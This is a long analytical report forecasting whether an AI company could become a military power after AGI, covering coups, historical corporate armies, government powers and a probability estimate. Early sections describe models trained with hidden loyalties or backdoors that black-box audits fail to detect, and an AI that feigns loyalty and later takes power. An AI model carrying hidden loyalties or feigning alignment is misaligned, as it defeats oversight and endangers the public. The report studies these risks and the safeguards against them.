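Researchers study detection by planting a hidden behaviour in a test model and seeing whether auditors can find it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that such behaviour can persist through safety training. Samuel Marks and colleagues later asked teams to find a model's hidden objective without telling them what it was. Examining the model's internal workings could uncover the objective, but under realistic conditions asking the model never did.

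In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small open models a hidden loyalty to a particular politician, then audited them using only what the models wrote. The auditor couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones. Knowing whom the loyalty served helped, but the audits still rarely succeeded. Checking the training data worked considerably better.

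An auditor who suspected a plot inside an AI company would have a short list of people the plot might serve, starting with the chief executive. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that such a list would help but wouldn't be enough. The more promising methods require access to the training data or the model's internal workings, which the company controls, so an army that tests only the finished product is using the weakest kind of audit.

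The planted loyalty also appeared much less consistently in conversations unlike those the researchers had trained it on. A coup would need thousands of machines to act together in a new situation that the plotters could hardly rehearse. Lamerton and Roger think that a well-resourced attacker could make a loyalty more reliable. But their models were chatbots that were much smaller than frontier models and controlled no weapons, so the study is better evidence about the limits of outside audits than about the chance of a coup.

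### Objections

Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, and they have good reason to be cautious about weapons that act on their own. FPV drones still needed pilots in 2026, and the Pentagon took seven months just to replace Claude. Forethought replies that competition between rival powers would force armies to hurry, and that a few automated battalions might be enough for a coup. Competition could well do so eventually, but five years is a short time to replace soldiers. Past coups by small forces are also a poor guide to the United States, where a few rebel battalions would face a very large human army. Slow adoption is probably the biggest obstacle to a company-led coup within five years of AGI.

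The Pentagon also buys from several AI companies, so no single company could corrupt everything it uses. However, separate suppliers offer little protection if they all design their products with the same developer's AI. Forethought therefore wants different developers' AI to design and pilot different weapons. This would reduce the weapons' quality only a little while several leading companies have similarly capable AI. If one company were far ahead, the army would have to accept worse weapons in return for protection against a coup, and it might refuse during a war.

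Human command is another reason for doubt, since officers decide when today's weapons are used and are responsible for using them lawfully. This offers little protection against a president whom the officers already obey, but more against a company, provided that officers can stop the machines without the AI's cooperation. Armies could also train the machines to refuse unlawful orders, but many commanders would be reluctant to let a weapon judge what is lawful.

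Whether rival developers would keep one another in check depends on how far ahead AI would let the leader get, which is disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that automated research lets the leader pull further and further ahead until nobody can resist it. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI takes over much human work but never lets one actor prevail militarily over all others. Evidence from before AGI can't settle the dispute. Forethought acknowledges some trends against concentration, noting that more than twenty groups have trained very expensive models since 2020. It thinks a coup would be considerably more likely with only one leading developer, but still a serious risk with several. Rivals could supply expert auditors and alternative weapons, but neither would help if the company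 refused to let outsiders examine its models.

Some people also believe that nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI, so a chief executive couldn't rely on its loyalty either. Forethought accepts that someone might stage a coup with AI that only pretended to be loyal, and hold power until the AI took it. Will_aldred's question still covers such a future if people survive but aren't in charge.

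### The proposed safeguards

Several proposals apply inside the company. Forethought wants developers to train AI workers to refuse to plant loyalties or evade security, to log how staff use internal models, and to give independent auditors the training data and code. It also wants security measures to apply to senior executives as well as junior staff. Stix and colleagues would limit employees' access to what their jobs require, and create an oversight board and a separate team to supervise internal use. They also want companies to tell selected government agencies what their internal models can do.

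The army could take other measures. It could divide control of autonomous weapons among many officers, each commanding a small group, or require several people to approve any order to a large group. Autonomous weapons should have a remote off switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, banning these weapons from firing at their own country's citizens.

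Forethought would have governments supervise any private research into weapons powerful enough for a coup, along with ordinary drone and robot factories that could quickly switch to making such weapons. It would also avoid merging the leading developers into one national project unless other risks made that necessary, because a merger could leave every important system dependent on the same AI.

Forethought recognises that a chief executive could weaken or abolish many of the internal rules. It hopes that well-established rules would be harder to remove, and that leaders who never see a clear opportunity may never consider a coup. Divided command, separate suppliers and independent off switches seem more dependable as protection against a company, because the company can't remove them alone. They would also protect the army from loyalties that its auditors had missed.

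### A military power or a new government

A successful coup would give control of the army to particular people, who might not share it with their company. A model loyal only to the chief executive would not serve the board, the shareholders or the staff, and many of them might learn of the plot only when the public did. Forethought points out that the new ruler could later replace even close allies with AI.

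Whether the company would then count as a military power depends on how its leaders ruled.

| Situation five years after AGI | Who directs the force | Is the company a military power? |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive has openly become head of state | The new head of state | Probably not, unless control by its leader is enough |
| The company directs the army behind a nominal government | The company's leaders | Yes |
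| The army's machines have a hidden loyalty that nobody has used | Officers, as far as anyone knows | Arguably yes, but the question would resolve No |
| A president has used the company's AI to seize power | The president | No |

The first case fits the definition of captured force, since a company's leader controls the state's army. But most people would say the country was still the military power, with a new ruler. The company might continue as a business, become a government department or disappear.

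A chief executive who had seized power would have good reasons to take office openly. Heads of state can collect taxes, appoint judges and sign treaties, and officials are more likely to obey them. The earlier in the five years a coup succeeded, the more time its leaders would have to become an ordinary government. An early, complete coup might therefore be less likely to make the question resolve Yes than a late or partial one.

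## How states have armed, restrained and absorbed companies

Companies have commanded armies before. The English East India Company began as a trading firm with no right to make war, but it went on to conquer much of India with its own soldiers. Its history and those of the Dutch East India Company and the Russian mercenary group Wagner suggest what a company needs to arm itself and how its home state regains control.

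### Companies that commanded armies

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1661 Charles II added the right to build forts, send out warships and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. The company made limited use of these powers for almost a century, because its income came from trade and soldiers were expensive. It had about 3,000 regular troops in 1750.

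The company paid for a large army with taxes from the territory it controlled, and used the army to conquer more. It defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor let it collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The company had around 26,000 troops in 1763 and 67,000 in 1778. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) puts the number in 1803 at about 200,000, twice the size of the British army. Most of the company's soldiers were Indians under British officers.

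Distance helped too. A letter from London took around six months to reach Bengal, so ministers and even the company's own directors often learned of a war long after it had begun.

The British state took control of the East India Company in stages. When the company ran short of money in 1772 and asked for a loan, Parliament took the opportunity to pass a 1773 law giving the government some say over how the company ruled. A 1784 law put its political and military decisions under a government board. Later laws ended its trading monopoly and then its trade, but it kept its army until 1858, when Parliament transferred the army and the territory to the Crown after many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857. Parliament could have acted much earlier, but the company had agreed in 1767 to pay the government £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares.

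The Dutch East India Company, or VOC, was allowed by its founding charter of 1602 to keep soldiers, build forts and sign treaties in the name of the Dutch parliament. It used force to control the supply of spices, most brutally in 1621, when it killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg. At its height it had about 10,000 soldiers. A war with Britain in the 1780s ruined its finances. The Dutch government replaced its directors in 1796 and let the charter lapse at the end of 1799, taking over its possessions and debts.

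Wagner is a better guide to how a modern state behaves. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with government catering contracts, helped found it in 2014. Mercenary work is a crime in Russia, so Wagner had no charter and depended on the Kremlin's tolerance. It fought in Ukraine and Syria and sold protection to African governments, partly in return for access to gold and other minerals. In March 2022 it had perhaps 1,000 fighters in Ukraine. Russia then let it recruit in prisons, and by January 2023 US officials estimated that it had 50,000 fighters in Ukraine, 40,000 of them convicts. President Putin later said the state had spent 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, on Wagner's pay and bonuses in one year.

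In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered groups like Wagner to sign contracts with it by 1 July, but Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his men occupied a military headquarters in southern Russia and drove towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. Few regular troops joined them or tried to stop them. Prigozhin turned back within a day, under a deal that the president of Belarus brokered, and died in a plane crash two months later. Many of his fighters joined forces under state command, and the defence ministry's new Africa Corps took over most of Wagner's work in Africa.

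| Company | Permission | What paid for its force | Peak size | How long the state took to regain control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English East India Company | Royal charters | Taxes in India | 200,000 or more | 85 years, from 1773 to 1858 |
| VOC | Charter of 1602 | The spice trade | about 10,000 | Under four years, from 1796 to 1799 |
| Wagner | The Kremlin's tolerance | State money and African minerals | about 50,000 | Months, from June 2023 |

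None of these companies built a large force against the wishes of its home state. Each had formal or tacit permission, and enough income from territory, trade or the state itself to pay soldiers. Each eventually lost its force to the state. We can't tell from three famous cases how often this happens, and companies that a government disarmed early have left much less of a record. But the cases suggest that a company's own government is usually what makes a corporate army possible.

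An AI company already has the income and wouldn't need to conquer anything to keep it. It lacks permission, and it also lacks distance, because police can reach its offices and data centres. After AGI, the speed of events could partly replace distance. If events that once took a year took a fortnight, ministers in the same city might be as badly informed as ministers in London were about Bengal.

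Companies have armed at very different speeds, which matters for a five-year deadline. The East India Company's army grew almost ninefold between 1750 and 1763, doubling about every four years, so five years would allow only one doubling. Wagner grew about fiftyfold in under a year because a state gave it men, weapons and money. An AI company with similar help could arm itself well within five years.

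### Laws against private armies

In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), the political scientist Janice Thomson argued that states stopped licensing private violence largely because it repeatedly drew them into conflicts they hadn't chosen. The laws that replaced that licensing now cover most of what an AI company would have to do to arm itself.

All 50 American states restrict private military activity, and the Supreme Court upheld one such law in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886). The Illinois law prohibited any "body of men" outside the official militia from forming a military company. Other state laws tend to describe people who train or parade together, so a corporation could argue that these laws don't apply to a warehouse of drones without soldiers.

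Weapons laws close most of that gap. Federal law treats bombs, grenades and many rockets as "destructive devices", which private owners must register, and a company needs a federal licence to manufacture explosives. Flying an armed drone without permission from the aviation regulator carries a fine of up to $25,000, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Breaking the registration rules can mean ten years in prison, which is likely to deter executives more than the fine.

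Companies that make items on the US munitions list must also register with the State Department, even if they never export anything. A developer that openly began making weapons would therefore be on a government list from the start, and it would need a licence to export them. The Neutrality Act makes it a crime to launch a military expedition from the United States against a country with which the United States is at peace. Export controls can also apply to AI models, as the temporary restrictions on Mythos showed.

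The main law on cyber attacks is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It makes unauthorised access to computers a crime and lets victims sue, but exempts lawful investigations and intelligence work by government agencies. Most of its offences require intent, so it is poorly suited to the break-ins of 2026, which nobody at the companies seems to have ordered, but well suited to a case where an executive deliberately attacked someone.

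These laws would seriously hinder a company acting alone. They would do much less to stop a company the government wants armed, because most of what they prohibit is allowed with a licence, a contract or an official exemption.

### Powers to compel a company

The US government can also compel companies to act. The power officials mention most often is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned this wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. In March 2020, for example, President Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators. The company had a contract within two weeks and completed an order for 30,000 by the end of August.

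In 2023, President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their largest training runs and their safety tests. Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. But priority orders work best for something a company already makes. An order to retrain a model so that it refused less would be closer to a demand for a new product, and courts haven't settled whether the Act allows that.

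Officials may be willing to stretch the law. In November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, Hegseth and his deputy discussed using the Act to press the company's board to reinstate him, according to a Washington Post story summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. Under the plan, Nvidia would have had to move production to military projects, which would have cut its profits. The Pentagon denied that the discussions took place, and an expert on the Act said the law didn't support such a plan (The Daily Beast, 2026). The board reinstated the chief executive less than two weeks after he left. Trump had publicly called for his return and telephoned a board meeting, so informal pressure may have been enough.

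Emergency powers can work faster. In December 1917 the government took over the country's railways two days after President Wilson announced it, and ran them until 1920. In 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of Montgomery Ward out of his office after the retailer defied wartime labour orders. But when President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 without a law authorising it, the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. Today's emergency laws are narrower than Wilson's. One lets the president block dealings involving foreign interests. Another lets him close or take over communications facilities during a war or a threat of war, and this power might be enough to disconnect a data centre.

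The government can also become a shareholder. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counted federal stakes in 40 companies and described them as bids for control, unlike the rescues of earlier decades. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) found that the Pentagon had never stated a legal basis for its holdings and that the likely justifications fail. Even a small stake can give the government a veto over particular decisions if it is a "golden share", like the one the government holds in US Steel.

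*Nationalisation* would give the most control, but in peacetime it would almost certainly need a new law. The Constitution also requires fair compensation, and buying even one leading developer at the market price would be very expensive. Anthropic's listing valued it at almost $2 trillion, about twice annual US military spending. Congress can act quickly after a shock. It made airport security a federal responsibility ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the new agency took another year to replace the private screeners.

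| Power | What it can compel | How fast | Use on an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and private-army laws | Seizure of weapons, prosecution | Days for a raid, once investigators have evidence | No known case |
| Export controls | An end to foreign sales or access | At once | Access to Anthropic's Mythos |
| Computer crime law | Prosecution, damages | Months or years | No known prosecution over the 2026 break-ins |
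| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders, information | Days or weeks | Reporting rules from 2023; a threat to Anthropic |
| Emergency seizure | Government management | Days, unless a court intervenes | None |
| Shareholding | Votes, sometimes a veto | Weeks, if the company agrees | None in OpenAI or Anthropic when traders were betting on one in July 2026 |
| Nationalisation | Everything the company does | Weeks or months to pass a law, longer to take over | None |

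The government is also a large customer, and it used that power when it excluded Anthropic from Pentagon contracts. But no administration has used its strongest powers on a frontier developer, so nobody knows how well they would work. Officials could occupy a laboratory in a day and still be unable to run it if the researchers resigned or the model's weights were also on servers abroad.

### How China ties AI companies to its armed forces

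Chinese companies have less room to resist the state. The Communist Party expects any firm with at least three party members to have a party branch, and company law requires firms to support the branch's activities. A 2017 law requires organisations to help with intelligence work. The state also encourages civilian firms to develop technology that the armed forces can use, under a policy called military-civil fusion, which President Xi Jinping oversees through a party commission.

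The state also holds small but powerful stakes. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and received one of its three board seats. The influence comes from the rights attached to the shares, as with an American golden share.

China's National Defense Mobilization Law lets the state requisition civilian property and assign work to companies and individuals in wartime. According to Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, China revised the law in late August 2026, for the first time since 2010. The article warns that the change could extend the old doctrine of "people's war", in which civilians support the army, to AI and cyberspace. An AI company's staff, data centres and models could presumably be useful in such a mobilisation.

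The Chinese government has shown that it can act quickly against a company. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares in what would have been the largest listing in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Ten days before that decision, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators. He later gave up control of the company.

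A Chinese AI company is therefore less likely than an American one to become a military power against its government's wishes. It may be more likely to do dangerous work for the armed forces, but the party would decide how to use the results. But party officials on a company's board can't necessarily tell whether a model has a hidden loyalty. The help the army actually gets may also differ from what the law requires. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone, including the army, can use those models without asking.

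### The argument over nationalisation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for expecting a government takeover in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but lost a 100-hour ground war to a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and he doesn't believe a government would let a start-up control such a technology. He thinks the government project could be a close partnership with companies, like the Pentagon's with its aircraft makers, without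 formal nationalisation.

Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, also expects governments to take control, but he thinks they could do it with much less effort. Officials could control AGI without building it themselves, by visiting the company, with armed officers if necessary, and telling it that they want a part in every important decision. Herd thinks that existing security laws would probably be enough, and that national security officials would notice AGI even if most politicians didn't. Moving abroad would only change which government controlled the company.

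The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that governments take over an industry because it is important to the military. Electricity, steel, explosives and computing are essential to modern armies, but governments mostly buy them from private firms. They protect their secrets in the last few steps of production, such as the design of a particular bomber, and leave the rest of the industry alone. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the government oversees almost the whole supply chain. Tabarrok thinks AGI will probably resemble electricity, an input that becomes a weapon only after someone combines it with other equipment and secret knowledge.

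The comparison with electricity suits some military uses better than others. A model that helps plan supply routes or design drones resembles electricity, since the army still needs lorries and factories. In cyber attack, the model is much closer to a finished weapon. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network when given only an objective. A thief who copied its weights would have most of that ability at once, whereas someone who stole the plans for a power station would still have to build it. Governments therefore have a strong reason to guard the leading laboratories, but they could do that without owning them.

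Events in 2026 fit Tabarrok's view fairly well. The Pentagon bought models from several companies and didn't try to build its own frontier model. But it also threatened to compel Anthropic, even though rival models were available and no one had announced AGI. That suggests Herd is right that officials would readily compel a company they thought was withholding something essential. Most forecasts of a full takeover by about 2030 fall between 20 and 50 per cent, which is consistent with both views.

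Others argue about whether a state takeover would be desirable. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, said in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025) that the government should prepare for nationalisation in case AGI threatens the constitutional order or the system of checks and balances. Ackerman (2026) argues from the left in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the state should expropriate the AI companies, without bailing out their owners, because they are dangerous and are embedding themselves in the security services.

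However, a government takeover could shift the danger from companies to the president. Beall wants to protect checks and balances, but a national project would probably answer to the president, who already commands the armed forces. Forethought's scenarios for AI-enabled coups include some led by presidents. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear coups or uprisings. He trusts democratic institutions to prevent this, but automation would replace many of the officials and soldiers who could refuse unlawful orders.

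Nationalisation would therefore make it much less likely that an AI company is a military power, but it would do little to stop a small group from controlling overwhelming force. It might increase that risk if it replaced several rival developers with one. Congress could reduce the danger by dividing control among several agencies and writing the limits into law, but that would take time, and a government that nationalised a company in a crisis would probably settle those details afterwards.

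### Washington's measures in late 2026

The Trump administration's most prominent measures have required little of the companies. On 29 September 2026, several leading developers signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal and external reviews of their work. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Congress had still not passed a broad AI law.

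On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, among its members. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* adds that the group reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role in managing AI. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

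An intelligence chief is well placed to learn about a company's secret capabilities. But the group is chartered to address threats without overregulating the industry, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton has also rejected a pause in development and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A government with that priority would be reluctant to disrupt the country's leading developer.

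The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that it coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, and that prosecutors may have to notify it before they bring charges. Its targets include companies engaged in unlawful conduct, but its founding memorandum emphasises protecting American AI from foreign states and criminals. Central coordination could help prosecutors build a complicated case against a developer, but it could also make it easier for political appointees to stop such a case.

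The US government has been moving towards letting private firms carry out cyber attacks on its behalf. On 12 August, Trump signed a memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which sets up a programme for approved US companies to spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt or destroy them. According to Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations*, a company must pass security vetting, sign a contract and propose an operation. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve every operation in writing, and they can't approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people or to count as an armed attack under international law. If a company hits an American system by mistake, it must stop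 at once and report it. The government may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company can lose if it breaks the contract.

Two further proposals would bring private firms into military work. Drafts of a new Pentagon cyber strategy encourage the use of contractors in operations against state-backed hackers, according to ECO's *Pentágono quer reforçar operações de ciberespionagem com empresas privadas* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic and other large AI companies have signalled that the Pentagon may use their strongest models for such work. A Senate version of the annual defence bill would create a trial programme under Cyber Command from March 2027 to the end of 2030. Contractors could break into military targets' systems but not disrupt or destroy them, according to Segye Ilbo's *美상원, 민간기업에 군사 해킹 작전 허용 법안 추진* (2026), a South Korean article based on Bloomberg's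 reporting. The bill's prospects were uncertain in early November. The House had passed its own version, but a July motion to move towards debate in the Senate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

These programmes give companies a state's permission to attack foreigners, as the chartered companies had, but they don't yet offer much income. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) points out that the August memorandum contains no apparent financial incentive and excludes the state-linked hackers who do the most damage. The memorandum also relies on the government exception in computer crime law, and no court has decided whether that exception covers contractors. A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in July would go further by reviving letters of marque, the licences that once let private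 ships seize enemy vessels. Participants would split their profits with the government, which would give them a reason to expand.

A company that attacks only targets officials approve is still a contractor, but over several years it could acquire experienced staff, intelligence about foreign networks and a legal reason to keep an attack model without safeguards. The East India Company's charter powers also grew over several decades, and each addition probably looked modest to the king who granted it.

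### Whether governments would act in time

The American government can act very quickly against an AI company when it wants to. Trump banned Anthropic three days after Hegseth's ultimatum in February 2026. The government responded much more slowly to the attack on Hugging Face in July. The White House accord came eleven weeks later and was voluntary, and the Super Intelligence Force's report isn't due until more than six months after the attack. By then, at the rate AISI measured, models would be able to handle cyber tasks about two and a half times as long as they could at the time of the attack. If that length doubled every month instead, it would grow about ninetyfold over the same period.

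The difference seems to be mainly motive. Anthropic had openly refused a demand from the Pentagon, while OpenAI's agents had caused an accident that the company helped to investigate. An AI company that wanted military power would therefore have good reason to stay on friendly terms with its government for as long as possible.

Governments would probably stop a hostile company from building its own military force, because the police could raid its factories and test sites before it had many weapons. The main exception is a company that builds civilian machines first and arms them only at the end.

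*Cyber capability* is harder to stop, because removing the model would also remove a commercial product and, in officials' view, part of the country's lead over China. The government is more likely to let the company keep the capability and try to regulate its use. The government would know about *supplier leverage* but might be unable to fix it quickly, since replacing even Claude took seven months.

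These powers are weakest against *captured force*, because they depend on people to enforce them, like the soldiers who removed Montgomery Ward's chairman. If a company's leaders secretly controlled enough of the army's machines, the government would have nobody reliable to enforce a court order or an emergency decree. Wagner had no such control in Russia, yet the army still let its armed convoy drive most of the way to Moscow. A government would need to act before its forces depended on AI that it couldn't independently check, which might be years before any sign of a plot.

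The government could also choose not to act because it benefits from the company. For decades, Britain had the legal authority to take over the East India Company's army but left it in place while the company kept bringing in money. An administration that relied on one developer to stay ahead of China, or whose leaders had financial or political ties to it, could likewise let the company's power grow with official approval. Five years is short enough that a government could put off the decision throughout.

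## A worked estimate and the evidence that would change it

A forecast of 6 per cent doesn't show what the forecaster doubts. One person may expect governments to build AGI themselves. Another may expect companies to build it and governments to disarm any that become dangerous. Both would enter a low number, but different news should change their minds. Splitting the question into steps makes the disagreement visible. The forecaster gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, then multiplies them. Four steps cover most of this question:

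- *Private control*: a company, rather than a government, controls the leading AI system after AGI arrives.
- *Lasting lead*: the system gives the company a military-grade advantage that lasts long enough to use.
- *Conversion*: within five years, the company turns that advantage into force it commands, or into enough leverage to make a major government change its policy.
- *Survival*: the state doesn't absorb or disarm the company before the five years are over.

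| Step | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private control | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Lasting lead | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Conversion | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Survival | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.4% | 4.0% | 20.4% |

These inputs are illustrative, and only some have published support. Like will_aldred's question, they are conditional on humanity surviving AGI. The middle result is close to the 6 per cent on Metaculus, but this doesn't confirm either figure, because equally defensible inputs would give 2 or 8 per cent.

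The high case is 51 times the low one. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because a forecaster would have to be wrong in the same direction on every step to reach either end. Changing one step at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows which step matters most.

| Step changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Private control | 3.0% | 5.1% |
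| Lasting lead | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Conversion | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Survival | 1.6% | 7.9% |

The survival estimate affects the result most because its high value is five times its low value. Someone with time to investigate only one step should probably study what governments would do.

### Which inputs have published support

*Private control* has the most support. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* puts the chance of a government-led project at 34 per cent, which leaves 0.66 for private control. That forecast was about the AIR-10 threshold for AI research rather than AGI, and covered only systems first built in the United States. The workshop's 90 per cent interval leaves a private share of 39 to 89 per cent, so the low and high values also have some support.

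Metaculus's forecasters are more confident in companies, and in October 2026 they gave an 87 per cent chance that the first AGI would come from a for-profit developer. In July 2025, forecasters on an older Metaculus question, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), gave for-profit groups a 76 per cent chance and governments 15 per cent. The probabilities for its six answers add up to 106 per cent, presumably because people forecast each one separately. Scaling them to total 100 per cent lowers the for-profit share to 72 per cent.

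The definition of control affects all these figures. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* counts the government as in control if it can make at least half of the important decisions just before AGI is developed and deployed. A joint project could meet that test while the company kept the weights and most of the staff. Such a company might still be militarily dangerous, so 0.66 may be a little low.

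Nobody seems to have published a probability for a *lasting lead*. Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a lead of one to three years could be decisive, which is a reason to care about this step but doesn't show that any company will get that far ahead. Current leads are much shorter. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the United States to be about two months ahead at the start of 2027 on each of three measures of AI ability. A single company's lead over its American rivals could be even shorter. The middle value of 0.6 therefore makes sense only if AI progress speeds up so much after AGI that a few months becomes a large gap. For anyone who doubts that, 0.4 or less is more reasonable.

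*Conversion* has no published probability either. The 0.4 is a judgement about how far a company could get in five years with cyber attacks, machines, contracts and hidden loyalties.

Forecasts of a US government takeover of AI companies give indirect evidence about *survival*. Most fall between 20 and 50 per cent by about 2030, and the Metaculus forecast for a takeover before 2029 was 23 per cent in June 2026. If the chance that a state would stop an armed company were also 23 per cent, survival would be 0.77 and the whole estimate about 12 per cent. The middle case sets survival at 0.25 because the forecasts cover AI companies in general, and officials would have much more reason to act against one that already has weapons or is pressing a government to change its policy. History doesn't settle the number, since the Kremlin broke up Wagner within months but Britain let the East India Company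 keep its army for 85 years after first intervening.

### Where multiplying misleads

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. People tend to estimate each step separately, and the steps often share a cause. A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an essay that uses this method, thought that many of its steps were positively correlated, which would make their joint probability higher than the product of their separate probabilities. For example, the commenter thought that low running costs for AGI and a huge expansion in chip production would probably occur together.

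Suppose that a company controls the leading system and that progress after AGI is equally likely to be fast or slow.

| | Lasting lead | Conversion | Survival | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 25.2% |
| Slow progress | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 12.75% |

The average for each step is the same as in the middle case. But the result is 8.4 per cent (the average of 12.75 per cent multiplied by 0.66), more than twice the earlier one, because the steps tend to succeed together when progress is fast.

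Dependence can also lower the estimate. If a large lead alarmed the government, the probability of survival might be 0.1 with fast progress and 0.4 with slow. The average would still be 0.25, but the final estimate would fall to 2.5 per cent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a large lead protects a company from its government or provokes the government to act. Both are plausible, because a government would want to stop a company that was far ahead but might be unable to if its own forces already ran on the company's AI.

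A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. The company that armed itself might not be the one with the best model. A firm in third place could own a million robots, or a contractor on a government-led project could keep a copy of the system. Suppose the main route has the 4 per cent chance estimated above and two others have a 2 per cent chance each. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.96 × 0.98 × 0.98), or 7.8 per cent. If the extra routes succeed only when the main one does, the chance stays at 4 per cent.

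Adding steps has the opposite effect. Many people hesitate to call anything more than 80 per cent likely, even when it follows almost automatically from what they have already assumed. Suppose a forecaster added four steps to the middle case, such as the company finding a site, buying parts, hiring staff and avoiding lawsuits. If each step were given a probability of 0.8, the estimate would fall from 4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. At a more realistic 0.97 each, it would fall only to 3.5 per cent, so much of the drop to 1.6 comes from reluctance to use high numbers.

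One safeguard is to write down an overall probability before working through the parts, then compare it with the probability the parts imply. The workshop's organisers did something similar by asking for the chance of a government-led project and, separately, the chance of each form it could take. The chances of the separate forms should add up to the overall chance. Seven of the 11 participants' answers matched exactly, three were out by one point and one was out by eight. A mismatch is a reason for the forecaster to reconsider both answers, since either could be wrong.

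### The estimate under each meaning of military power

The middle case requires force, or leverage strong enough to change a major government's policy. The estimate changes greatly if "military power" is limited to one of the four meanings given at the start of this report. These inputs are also illustrative.

| Meaning | Private control | Lasting lead | Conversion | Survival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
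| Own force | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.2% |
| Own capability | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 75% |
| Supplier leverage over a major power | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Captured force | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 1.0% |

*Own force* scores low on conversion because factories, explosives and launch sites take time, and low on survival because police can find them.

For *own capability*, a company needs only a frontier model that can still break through most defences, even if it isn't the leading system. Conversion is nearly automatic, because the ability comes with the model. Survival is also likely, since governments would have to take over every such company in the world to make the answer No.

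The *supplier leverage* row has a higher result than the middle case because its bar is lower. The company has to be able to deprive a major power's armed forces of something they would need months to replace, but it doesn't have to change the government's policy. If leverage over any country counted, the answer would arguably be Yes already, because SpaceX, which owns xAI, can switch off Ukraine's Starlink service. The forecast would then mostly be about whether that situation lasts.

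For *captured force*, conversion is very unlikely within five years, because an army would first have to automate much of its fighting and then fail to detect the hidden loyalty. The chance of survival is higher than for own force because the government would have few reliable forces left to resist with. Forethought's warning about exclusive access is a reason not to put the estimate for captured force at zero.

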